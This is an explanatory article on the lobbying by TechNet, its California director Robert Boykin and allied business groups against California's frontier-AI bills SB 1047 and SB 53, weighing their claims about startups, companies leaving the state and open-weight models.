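# Criticism of TechNet and Robert Boykin's lobbying against California's SB 1047 and SB 53

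## Who opposed the two bills, and what did TechNet and Robert Boykin say?

TechNet, an American trade association of technology companies, lobbied in 2024 and 2025 against two California bills on frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. TechNet lobbied mostly as part of a coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber). TechNet's California director, Robert Boykin, testified against SB 53 in July 2025.

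Wiener, the advocacy groups behind the bills, AI researchers and journalists all criticised the campaign, though mostly for claims that the industry made in general. At the July hearing, for example, Wiener told the committee that some opponents had made SB 1047 "seem much bigger than it was", and that some supporters had too (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). He added that part of the industry would oppose even "the most minimal thing". Boykin had testified shortly before, but Wiener did not name him or TechNet.

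### TechNet and its members

TechNet's *Our Story* describes the association as a bipartisan network of technology executives whose companies employ more than five million people. TechNet lobbies in Washington and in all fifty states. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) reports that companies want such groups for support and "to fight off any bills they don't want".

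Several developers of large AI models have joined TechNet. It announced OpenAI as a member at the same time as Scale AI, which supplies training data to model developers. Anthropic, which develops Claude, joined next, followed by Cohere, which makes models for businesses. Axios reported Cohere's joining on 1 October 2024. Senior executives of Google and Amazon sit on TechNet's Executive Council.

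Anthropic, which backed SB 53, had also joined TechNet, probably by October 2024. TechNet's notice welcoming the company is undated, but it appears directly below Cohere's in TechNet's *Member Announcements*, which seems to run from newest to oldest. The list doesn't record departures, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic was still a member on 11 September 2025, when its lobbyist spoke for SB 53 at a hearing where Boykin spoke against it. If it was, TechNet was opposing a bill that one of its own members had publicly endorsed. The coalition's July 2025 letter on SB 53 acknowledged some division in a heading about "competing viewpoints in industry".

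### The two bills and their opponents

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff briefing for the July hearing, summarises SB 1047. Before training a model large and costly enough to fall under the bill, a developer would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol and build in the capability to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. The bill would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee these requirements. One sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and works with its author. SB 1047 passed both houses with votes from both parties,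 but Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Wiener built much of SB 53 on their June 2025 report.

SB 53 relies on disclosure. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that causes injury or death, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Its sponsors were the youth-led advocacy group Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Center for AI Safety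 Action Fund did not sponsor it.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists votes of 37–0 in the Senate on 28 May 2025, 59–7 in the Assembly on 12 September, and 29–8 when the Senate approved the Assembly's changes on 13 September. The 37–0 vote is poor evidence of support for the provisions that TechNet disputed, because Wiener did not add the disclosure rules until 8 July. Before then, SB 53 consisted of whistleblower protection and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and CalChamber had taken no position on it.

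Eight business associations, including TechNet, CalChamber and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), signed the coalition's March 2024 letter opposing SB 1047. By September the list had grown to fourteen and included the National Venture Capital Association and several local chambers of commerce. The groups divided over SB 53. Chamber of Progress, another technology association, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, as did the Business Software Alliance (2025) in a letter of 21 August. TechNet, CalChamber, CCIA and the Insights Association chose "oppose unless amended", which commits a group to drop its opposition if the bill's author makes stated changes. In July the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, remarked that the line of Wiener's opponents was shorter than the year before.

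### Who spoke for TechNet, and when

Boykin did not work for TechNet during the fight over SB 1047. TechNet's announcement gives his first day as executive director for California and the Southwest as 17 March, without a year. The year must be 2025, because 17 March 2024 was a Sunday and Dylan Hoffman still signed the coalition's letter for TechNet nine days later. Boykin had previously lobbied for California's health plans, managed government relations at Argo AI and spent more than ten years on the staff of the State Assembly.

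The September 2024 letter lists TechNet but doesn't name any individuals. The 2024 claims therefore came from TechNet and its partners, and a critic who wants to hold Boykin responsible for them has to show that he repeated them.

### The case against SB 1047

In much of its first letter, dated 26 March, the coalition objected to duties it thought too vague to follow (CCIA, 2024). The bill then required a developer to make a "positive safety determination" before training a model. The developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, even after other people had modified it. The coalition asked how close was too close and what counted as a reasonable margin for safety. It also argued that the procedure was circular, because a developer has to train a model in order to test it, yet could not start training until it had established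 that the model was safe. False certification would have been perjury, and fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

Some of this was out of date within months. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, an appeal to legislators before the final votes, the coalition acknowledged that amendments had dealt with perjury and the timing of training, but maintained that they had not changed the core of the bill.

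The coalition's main objection was to liability for what other people do with a model. It argued that a developer who releases a model openly, publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can run or change it, cannot shut down every copy or monitor every use in order to report incidents. In the letter of 6 September 2024 asking Newsom for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its partners gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on data about chemical or biological weapons that the original developer never used. They compared the bill to a law requiring the designer of an engine to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around it. The comparison is not quite accurate, because the same letter quotes the bill's standard as "reasonable care", which is less than a guarantee, although the coalition doubted that any developer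 could know when its care had been reasonable.

The March letter does not mention harm to startups, but it is prominent in the September letter, where the coalition wrote that the effects would go "far beyond 'Big Tech'" and reach startups, small businesses, independent laboratories and academics. The coalition argued that these groups "stand to lose the possibility of building on" the latest models, not that they would have to write safety protocols themselves. Much of the predicted harm therefore depended on large developers ceasing to release their models openly under SB 1047.

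The coalition predicted departures in both letters but named no company that planned to leave. In March it wrote that the bill would encourage developers to move to other states. In September it warned of investment going to other technology centres in the United States and abroad, cloud customers leaving American providers because of the bill's identity checks, and tens of millions of dollars in lost state revenue. It noted that 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which measures how much the state had to lose but not how likely the loss was.

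The coalition was less consistent about the dangers themselves. In September it objected that SB 1047 would regulate a technology nobody had built yet, against threats that "in no way appear to be imminent". But it also complained in both letters that a threshold based on size would miss smaller models capable of serious harm, and in March it had called the risks from these "very real". The two views are compatible if, for instance, present dangers come from small models and remote ones from large models, but the coalition did not spell out any such position.

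Finally, the coalition argued that the federal government should set the rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers of models that posed serious national risks to notify the federal government and share their safety tests, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology was writing guidelines for testing. On this view, state definitions that differed from federal ones would add cost and confusion without adding safety. But the coalition told Newsom that it would support a California executive order, or a bill the following year, modelled on the federal measures. Its milder stance on SB 53 is compatible with that offer.

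### Boykin's testimony of 16 July 2025

The committee allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber spoke first against the bill, and Boykin spoke second, according to CalMatters. Boykin said that TechNet supported the goal of transparency and recognised that the bill was a working draft, but opposed it unless Wiener amended it. He then raised three concerns.

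Boykin first objected to the bill's scope. He said that once a company crossed the computing threshold, the bill applied to all of its models, and so might regulate "small lotus tools" just because a large developer had made them. That phrase, from the transcript, is almost certainly a transcription error, probably for "low-risk tools"; the same transcript has "center" for "senator" a few lines earlier. He proposed that the law consider each model's capabilities and risk instead of the company's size. His description of the bill was fair in outline but too sweeping. The July text covered only foundation models, which are trained on broad data for general use, and it let a developer leave models without material catastrophic risk out of its safety protocol if it explained how it did so. The coalition's written complaint was more exact. It said the bill put the burden of justifying such exclusions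 on the developer.

Second, Boykin said that publishing details of cybersecurity protocols, internal testing and "the reproduction of risk assessments" might expose trade secrets or help attackers. The last phrase seems to refer to a clause that required developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. He wanted disclosures to be detailed enough for oversight but too general for an adversary to exploit. Wiener had already told the committee that companies could redact trade secrets, so the dispute was over how much protection redaction gives.

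In his last point, Boykin noted that many companies already invest in red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and in monitoring after release. He wanted the bill to strengthen that culture, and suggested that incident reporting "may be better suited for national coordination" because incidents cross industries and borders. In 2024, the coalition had argued that frontier AI safety as a whole called for federal rules. Boykin's argument was much narrower, since it concerned only one provision, and he made it tentatively.

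Boykin did not say that SB 53 would hurt startups, end open release or drive companies out of California. People who attribute these claims to him may be thinking of other opponents. In a letter excerpted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Chamber of Progress argued that the protocols would burden startups and could push AI development out of the state or abroad. Daylami's testimony, if anything, pointed the other way. She said small developers can build models as risky as those of large ones, so a bill about large developers was too narrow as well as too broad.

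TechNet's written position went further than Boykin's two-minute testimony. In its July letter, the coalition directly addressed open-source models, arguing that a developer cannot report incidents in systems that others have modified and now control. It also asked for narrower whistleblower rules, 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and permission to use companies' existing model cards instead of a new transparency report. These demands can be attributed to TechNet because it later joined CalChamber and CCIA in referring to "our July 12th letter". The committee passed the bill 10–0.

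### The September hearing

Boykin spoke on SB 53 again on 11 September 2025, after Wiener had narrowed the bill, partly to address opponents' objections. At that hearing, Daylami said CalChamber remained opposed unless the bill was amended, and referred the committee to CalChamber's letter for the reasons. Boykin then spoke two sentences, according to CalMatters' transcript, aligning his comments with CalChamber's and thanking Wiener for his work.

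The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, reproduces a joint letter from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet. The three groups acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but kept most of their objections. They still wanted the law to apply according to a model's risk instead of its developer's revenue, and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. They wanted the bill to state explicitly that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model. They doubted that the Office of Emergency Services could keep confidential risk summaries safe from hackers, and they thought a fine of up to $1 million was too high for what might be a paperwork error. The committee approved the bill 12–1.

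## Would the bills have hurt startups or driven AI companies out of California?

Opponents of SB 1047 made three economic predictions, often without distinguishing between them: that the bill would regulate startups, that it would hurt startups it didn't regulate by making large models scarcer or frightening investors, and that AI companies would leave the state. TechNet's coalition relied on the last two. The claim that the bill would regulate startups came mainly from investors, above all the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wiener addressed his most detailed reply, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), to those two firms and did not mention TechNet in it.

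### Would startups have had to comply?

Wiener wrote on 1 July 2024 that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, which meant "only large labs, not startups". But the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had no cost threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough computing power to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. Developers tend to need less computing power over time to get the same performance, so the second test might have covered much smaller companies within a few years. Wiener said he added the $100 million condition partly to keep startups out.

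Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that SB 1047 still covered startups. The firm said that even early-stage AI companies "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs, and pointed to several that had raised more than that. But a startup that raises $100 million may not spend it all on a single training run, and the run also had to use more than 10^26 operations. A few heavily funded startups could still have met both conditions. SB 1047 had no exemption for companies with little revenue, so Wiener's statement was true of nearly all startups but not necessarily all.

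Andreessen Horowitz had a better point about fine-tuning. The California Legislature's text of 3 July 2024 also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, and set no minimum cost for this. The firm weakened its case by saying that three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, already exceeded that figure. Their developers had trained them from scratch, but the provision counted only the computing used to modify a covered model. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the July text applied the term "developer" only to those who used enough computing to pass a threshold. The final bill added a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning.

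The firm also argued that the thresholds would become outdated, like the 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. Engine (2024), a non-profit that lobbies for startups, made a similar argument. Both overlooked that a model had to meet the cost threshold as well as the computing threshold. If computing became cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the bill. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the state could have revised the computing thresholds from 2027 but not the dollar amounts. NetChoice (2024), another technology trade association, objected that nobody could reliably determine the "average market price" of computing used in the cost test. The bill asked only for the developer's reasonable assessment, so the difficulty would have mattered mainly to companies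 spending close to $100 million.

Some criticism addressed outdated bill text. On 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) criticized the requirement to "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, which the July text had already replaced with "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk.

The table compares the two bills' duties for three imaginary companies. It uses the final text of SB 1047 in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and the enacted law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), both from AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. It assumes that $5 million buys far fewer than 10^26 operations.

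| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Startup that spends $5 million on training a model | No developer duties, even if it is fine-tuning a covered model | No developer duties |
| Developer above 10^26 operations, with $200 million in revenue | If the computing cost more than $100 million: cybersecurity, a safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; risk assessment and safeguards before release; annual outside audits and compliance statements; incident reports within 72 hours. If it cost less: none of these | A basic transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection |
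| Developer above 10^26 operations, with $600 million in revenue | The same as for the company with $200 million | The same, plus a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports to the state on risks from internal use, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns |

Under SB 53, the company with $200 million in revenue has to publish only a website and contact details, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. Fines of up to $1 million apply only to large frontier developers, so this company would not be fined even if it failed to report an incident. A whistleblower could still sue it. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because the definition covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, the necessary computing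 power.

The argument that thresholds become outdated applies better to SB 53 than to SB 1047. As computing becomes cheaper, smaller companies will be able to train models above 10^26 operations. Because SB 53 has no cost condition, they would then have the light duties in the table's middle row, unless the legislature changes the definition. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

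### Would founders have risked prison?

Over 140 companies signed Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter claimed that the bill's perjury penalty could put developers in jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Wiener called this "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, and that a mistaken prediction or a harm caused by a model would not qualify.

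The claim had a source in the bill. Under the April version, a developer could escape most duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that its model qualified for an exemption. Other developers had to certify every year that they were complying. But the same version treated a developer who wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The July version kept the annual certification and required the chief technology officer or someone more senior, not ordinary programmers, to sign it.

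Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful argument. It accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, and described California's standard as willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts. It objected that officers would have to swear to estimates of how likely and serious future harms were. They might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote danger, and lawyers would tell them to list every risk they could think of, making the documents less useful. This is a reasonable objection to the drafting, but it does not support Y Combinator's claim, since someone who fails to foresee a misuse does not know about it.

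Wiener removed the perjury clause in August. The final text calls for a signed "statement of compliance" and does not mention perjury. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that the amended bill made lying to the government a civil matter instead of a criminal one. The change also removed the basis for a prediction by Chamber of Progress, which had called the threat of perjury "a surefire way to force developers to flee California" in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

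### Could the bill have hurt startups it did not regulate?

Engine made the best argument that even startups below the thresholds could be hurt. Some startups build their own models, but others adapt open models or pay to use existing ones, and those startups benefit when many developers compete on price and quality. If legal risk led some developers to stop building models, or to build them outside California, startups would have fewer to choose from. Engine thought open models mattered most because they spare startups the most expensive part of the work. Andreessen Horowitz added that a startup could suddenly lose a model it depended on if the attorney general obtained an order shutting the model down.

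Wiener replied that the bill would change little for the large developers, which had already promised to test their models for safety. He also argued that it created less liability than existing law. Anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer, he wrote, whereas under SB 1047 only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Andreessen Horowitz responded that contracts with users limit developers' existing liability. But the California case it cited concerns purely economic losses, whereas SB 1047 mostly covered deaths, injuries and physical damage.

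Wiener's description of the bill was also too narrow. The final text allowed penalties for violations that posed an imminent threat to public safety, even if no harm had occurred, and let the attorney general seek injunctions. It also required audits and gave the state a way to enforce what had been voluntary promises. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, was more candid, saying in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* that "liability is alien to tech" and that companies feared being held to the standards that apply to most other products. On that account, the bill deliberately added legal risk for large developers.

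Whether the added risk would have reached startups depends on how those developers responded, and they disagreed about the bill. Meta told legislators that it would deter innovation and discourage open releases. Brice reported that Anthropic told Newsom the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its possible harms to the industry, though the company still worried about overly broad enforcement. Neither Engine nor the venture capital association estimated how many models would disappear or how much investment startups would lose. The claim that the bill would indirectly hurt startups is plausible, but its supporters gave no reason to think the effect would be large.

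### Would companies have left?

Y Combinator argued that companies outside California would be "free from this burden", which would give developers a massive incentive to move. OpenAI (2024) predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". The venture capital association made a more modest claim that is harder to dismiss. It noted that California relies heavily on capital gains taxes, so losing even a few AI startups could reduce the state's revenue.

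Wiener answered that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), his office dismissed the prediction that companies would leave as a "tired argument" that the industry had also made about the state's data privacy law.

Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out that this was not in the bill. The final text defines a developer as a person who trains a covered model, and contains no clause about doing business in the state. SB 53 has no such clause either. The firm concluded that courts would presume that the law stopped at California's borders, so developers could avoid it by leaving. In the same letter, it also argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because it burdened interstate commerce too heavily. Lawyers often make alternative arguments,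 but the first of these weakens the second, because a law that out-of-state companies can ignore burdens them less. Wiener's reading seems plausible for a company that offers its model to Californians, since the bill regulated release as well as training, but the veto meant that no court had to decide.

Even if Wiener was right about the bill's reach, his answer about headquarters didn't address Lofgren's other possibility, that companies would withhold models from Californians. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta had recently announced they would hold back AI products in the European Union because of its regulations. So large companies do sometimes give up part of a market, at least for a while. Wiener thought none would give up California, then the world's fifth-largest economy.

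According to The Markup, Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator that people in technology had said "everyone was going to leave California" over the 2018 privacy law, and that it did not happen. This is a good reason to discount predictions of an exodus, but it doesn't rule out smaller losses, and SB 1047 would have imposed different duties from the privacy law. Andreessen Horowitz replied that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. These figures cover the whole technology sector, and the firm did not show that regulation had caused the ranking or the job losses.

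The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation* cited unnamed sources who said that, while the bill was pending, OpenAI had paused an expansion of its San Francisco offices because of regulatory uncertainty. OpenAI did not mention the pause in its letter, and pausing an expansion is a much smaller step than leaving California.

### What has happened since

SB 1047 never took effect, so its effects can't be observed. California's later growth neither refutes nor vindicates the bill's opponents, who can say that the veto prevented the damage. At most, the figures for 2024 show how investors behaved while the bill was pending. According to the venture capital association, more than 850 Californian AI startups had raised $31 billion that year by early August. The association's total of $159 billion since 2020 averages roughly $35 billion a year, so funding was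 running well above average even though the Senate had passed the bill 32–1 in May. Investors may have expected a veto, or the AI boom may have outweighed their concerns.

The effects of SB 53 are weak evidence of what SB 1047 would have done, because Wiener left several of SB 1047's requirements out of the second bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the omissions, including the shutdown capability, the duties before training, annual audits and penalties based on the cost of computing. Opponents had said that these provisions, among others, would drive developers away. If companies comply with SB 53 without difficulty, that counts against Chamber of Progress's prediction that SB 53 itself would push AI development out of the state.

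*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the governor's office, reports that California had 15.7 per cent of American AI job postings in 2024, against 8.8 per cent for Texas, and that Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI startups that year. These figures make it hard to argue that AI companies were already leaving California, but they are too early to show whether SB 53 drove any away, because the law did not take effect until January 2026.

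The governor's office also counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in California. Chamber of Progress (2024) had put the number at 35 in April 2024, as TechNet's coalition did that September. The difference does not show that three companies left. The governor's office does not name the list it used, so the two counts may rank companies differently. Even on a single list, the number could fall because a Californian company dropped out of the top 50 or a new company elsewhere entered it. Both counts also came before the law took effect.

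A proper test would compare California's share of AI funding, new companies and headquarters in 2026 with its share in earlier years. No AI company appears to have publicly given SB 53 as its reason for leaving, though founders who start a company elsewhere don't have to explain why. Other states' laws complicate any comparison. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a 2026 press release from Wiener's office, lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with the strongest laws on frontier AI safety. A developer that moved to New York or Illinois would still be in a state that regulates frontier models, while one that moved to Texas would not face those three states' laws merely because of where it was based.

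## Would SB 1047 have ended the open release of large AI models?

SB 1047 did not ban open-weight models (those whose parameters, or weights, are published), which many people in the debate called open source. But a law can discourage developers from publishing their models without banning it, and the coalition's warning about startups depended largely on that possibility.

### How the bill could have discouraged open release

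Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a newsletter article from July 2024, used Meta to explain the worry. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bombs, then publishes the weights. Anyone can download a copy and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. If somebody used the altered copy in an attack that caused mass casualties, Meta could not recall the copy or shut it down, but the attorney general could argue that Meta should never have published the original without better safeguards. Lawyers who foresaw such a case might advise Meta not to publish.

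The bill would not have covered any Llama model that Meta had published by then. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8×10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold. Critics worried about the next generation of models.

The newsletter Understanding AI compared Meta to a truck manufacturer. Someone can turn a truck into a bomb with fertiliser and diesel, but nobody would make the manufacturer certify that its trucks won't be used this way. A model that helps attackers may also help defenders, perhaps more, but it was unclear whether a court would let Meta count that benefit. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, told the newsletter that if SB 1047 stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

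### What the amendments changed

The coalition's first letter addressed the text of 20 March 2024. Wiener did not change the bill's provisions on shutdown and modified models in the California Legislature's version of 8 April. Those provisions defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession of "a person". Read literally, that could mean anybody, so a developer would have needed a way to switch off copies on strangers' machines. The developer could avoid this duty only by certifying that its model would be safe even after experts had fine-tuned it to bring out dangerous abilities. Any modified copy counted as a derivative, however much the person modifying it had spent.

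Wiener began to fix this in June. According to Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the first amendments removed the shutdown requirement for models released under a licence open to everyone. They also stopped counting a model as a derivative if it had been fine-tuned with more than 25 per cent of the computing used to train the original. A later amendment replaced that percentage with a fixed number of operations, and in August Wiener added a minimum cost.

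The table compares the spring text with the final one in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Subject | March and April 2024 | Final text | Was the coalition's objection met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives held by "a person", unless the developer had certified the model as safe | Only training, and models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Yes |
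| Incident reports | Every safety incident affecting a covered model | Incidents affecting the model or derivatives that the developer controls, within 72 hours of learning of them | Mostly |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities, or give "reasonable assurance" that safeguards would work | Take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | Partly |
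| Modified models | The original developer had to guard against misuse of any modified copy | Fine-tuning with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model with its own developer | Only for expensive modifications |

The change to "reasonable care" answered one of the better criticisms. On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open AI development, had told Wiener that developers could hardly give assurances about models that other people would modify. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. A week later Wiener dropped "reasonable assurance". Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would have to take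 the care that a reasonable person would have taken in their situation.

A careful developer could therefore have escaped liability even if its model contributed to a disaster. But a court judging whether a developer had been careful could have compared its safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Companies that keep their weights private can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, so a developer that had published its weights might have looked careless by comparison.

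### Who would have been responsible for a modified model?

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a covered model and publishes the weights. A stranger then spends $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove the safeguards, and a terrorist uses the result to make a biological weapon that kills many people.

The stranger would have had no duties under SB 1047, because fine-tuning on that scale did not make anyone a developer, though other laws would still have applied. The company would have been liable if it had failed to take reasonable care, for instance by never testing what the model could do without its safeguards, and releasing the model had "materially enabled" the attack. It would not have been liable if the terrorist could easily have managed without the model, or if the model had only repeated information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The fine for a first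 violation could have reached $15 million, a tenth of the computing cost, and the attorney general could also have sought damages. The bill would have voided any licence term that passed this liability on to the stranger.

If the second person to modify the model had used 4×10^25 operations at a cost of $40 million, that would have created a new covered model, and that person would have become its developer, with all of a developer's duties. The first company would have faced much less legal risk but kept some responsibility. Its own protocol would still have had to address the possibility that others would use its model to create another dangerous one, and the attorney general might still have argued that releasing the original model had made the harm possible.

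Responsibility would have shifted only if the fine-tuning passed both the computing and cost thresholds. Since 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024, reaching the computing threshold of 3×10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million. Someone who spent $15 million on fine-tuning would have passed the cost threshold but probably not the computing threshold, so the original developer would have remained responsible.

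The August amendments also appear to contain a drafting mistake. They added the $10 million condition to the definition of a derivative as well, so on a literal reading the $50,000 version was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. Few lawyers would have advised a client to rely on the loophole. Even on the literal reading, the company would have had to assess how modification could make its original model dangerous.

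### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its technology (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that developers would naturally respond by no longer releasing open models. She also warned that "kill switches" would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models, because no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off.

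Lofgren cited a federal report from the previous month, in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for the time being. She accepted that the dangers might turn out to justify the bill's precautions, but thought the current evidence suggested they would not. CalChamber (2024) publicised her letter two days later.

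In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dated 11 August, Wiener said that the requirement to be able to shut down a model applied only while the model was in the developer's possession, and ended once the developer released it openly. He called "kill switch" a mistaken name for the provision, although the California Senate Judiciary Committee had also used the term in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of the March text.

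Wiener was right about the purpose of the shutdown rule, but he overstated how clear it was. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), said that the models open-source developers downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But its summary of the amended definition applied the limit "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, and not to "a covered model", until the final text extended the limit to both.

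Wiener did not answer Lofgren's point about liability for other people's misuse, which mattered more to a company deciding whether to publish its model. Calvin addressed it when he explained the August amendments, writing that the original developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the person who caused the harm. This limited developers' liability, but it would not have reassured a company whose model was powerful enough to provide such help.

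### Why AI researchers disagreed

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, as did Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it.

In remarks quoted by CalChamber, Li said that restricting open development would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Students learn by studying open-weight models, and universities already have far less data and computing power than large companies. She thought a kill switch would make matters worse. Her argument is about what universities would lose if developers stopped publishing large models, not why developers would stop. The final bill did not require developers to shut down a university's copy, and it placed no developer duties on researchers whose fine-tuning stayed below the thresholds.

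Speaking after Wiener at a Y Combinator event in July, Ng said he "would have a hard time knowing" what he needed to do to comply, as Understanding AI reported. Even a careful company has a reason not to publish a model if it can't tell whether it has done enough to comply. Meta, LeCun's employer, had predicted that the bill would discourage open releases. Meta knew its own plans best, but it also had an interest in defeating the bill.

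The supporters saw the danger differently. Bengio and Hinton had signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. To anyone who takes that risk seriously, publishing the weights of a very powerful model is alarming because nobody can undo it. The International AI Safety Report, whose writing Bengio led, makes a related argument about AI in general. In a passage quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of SB 53, it warns that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible". Lofgren, by contrast, saw the lack of evidence as a reason to wait.

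### Was there still a deterrent?

R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, from a different group of opponents, acknowledged that the bill "would not ban any existing open-source model" but claimed that it would phase out open models near the frontier. The letter was about an earlier version of the bill. "Phasing out" is too strong for the final version, which would have let developers publish models of any size if they took reasonable care and the remaining risk was not unreasonable.

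But the same rule would have been harder to satisfy for an open model, because its developer has to rely on protections that others can remove, whereas a closed model's developer can add safeguards after release. The AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta, still complained of "undue burdens" on open development when it asked for a veto, though it did not say which provisions caused them.

Mowshowitz defended this result in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He argued that if any fine-tuning ended the original developer's responsibility, open models would in effect have no safety rules, because developers could add safeguards that were trivial to remove. This is a good reason to hold the original developer responsible for cheap modifications. It is also an admission that the bill might stop some releases, and the coalition was entitled to object to that even after the amendments.

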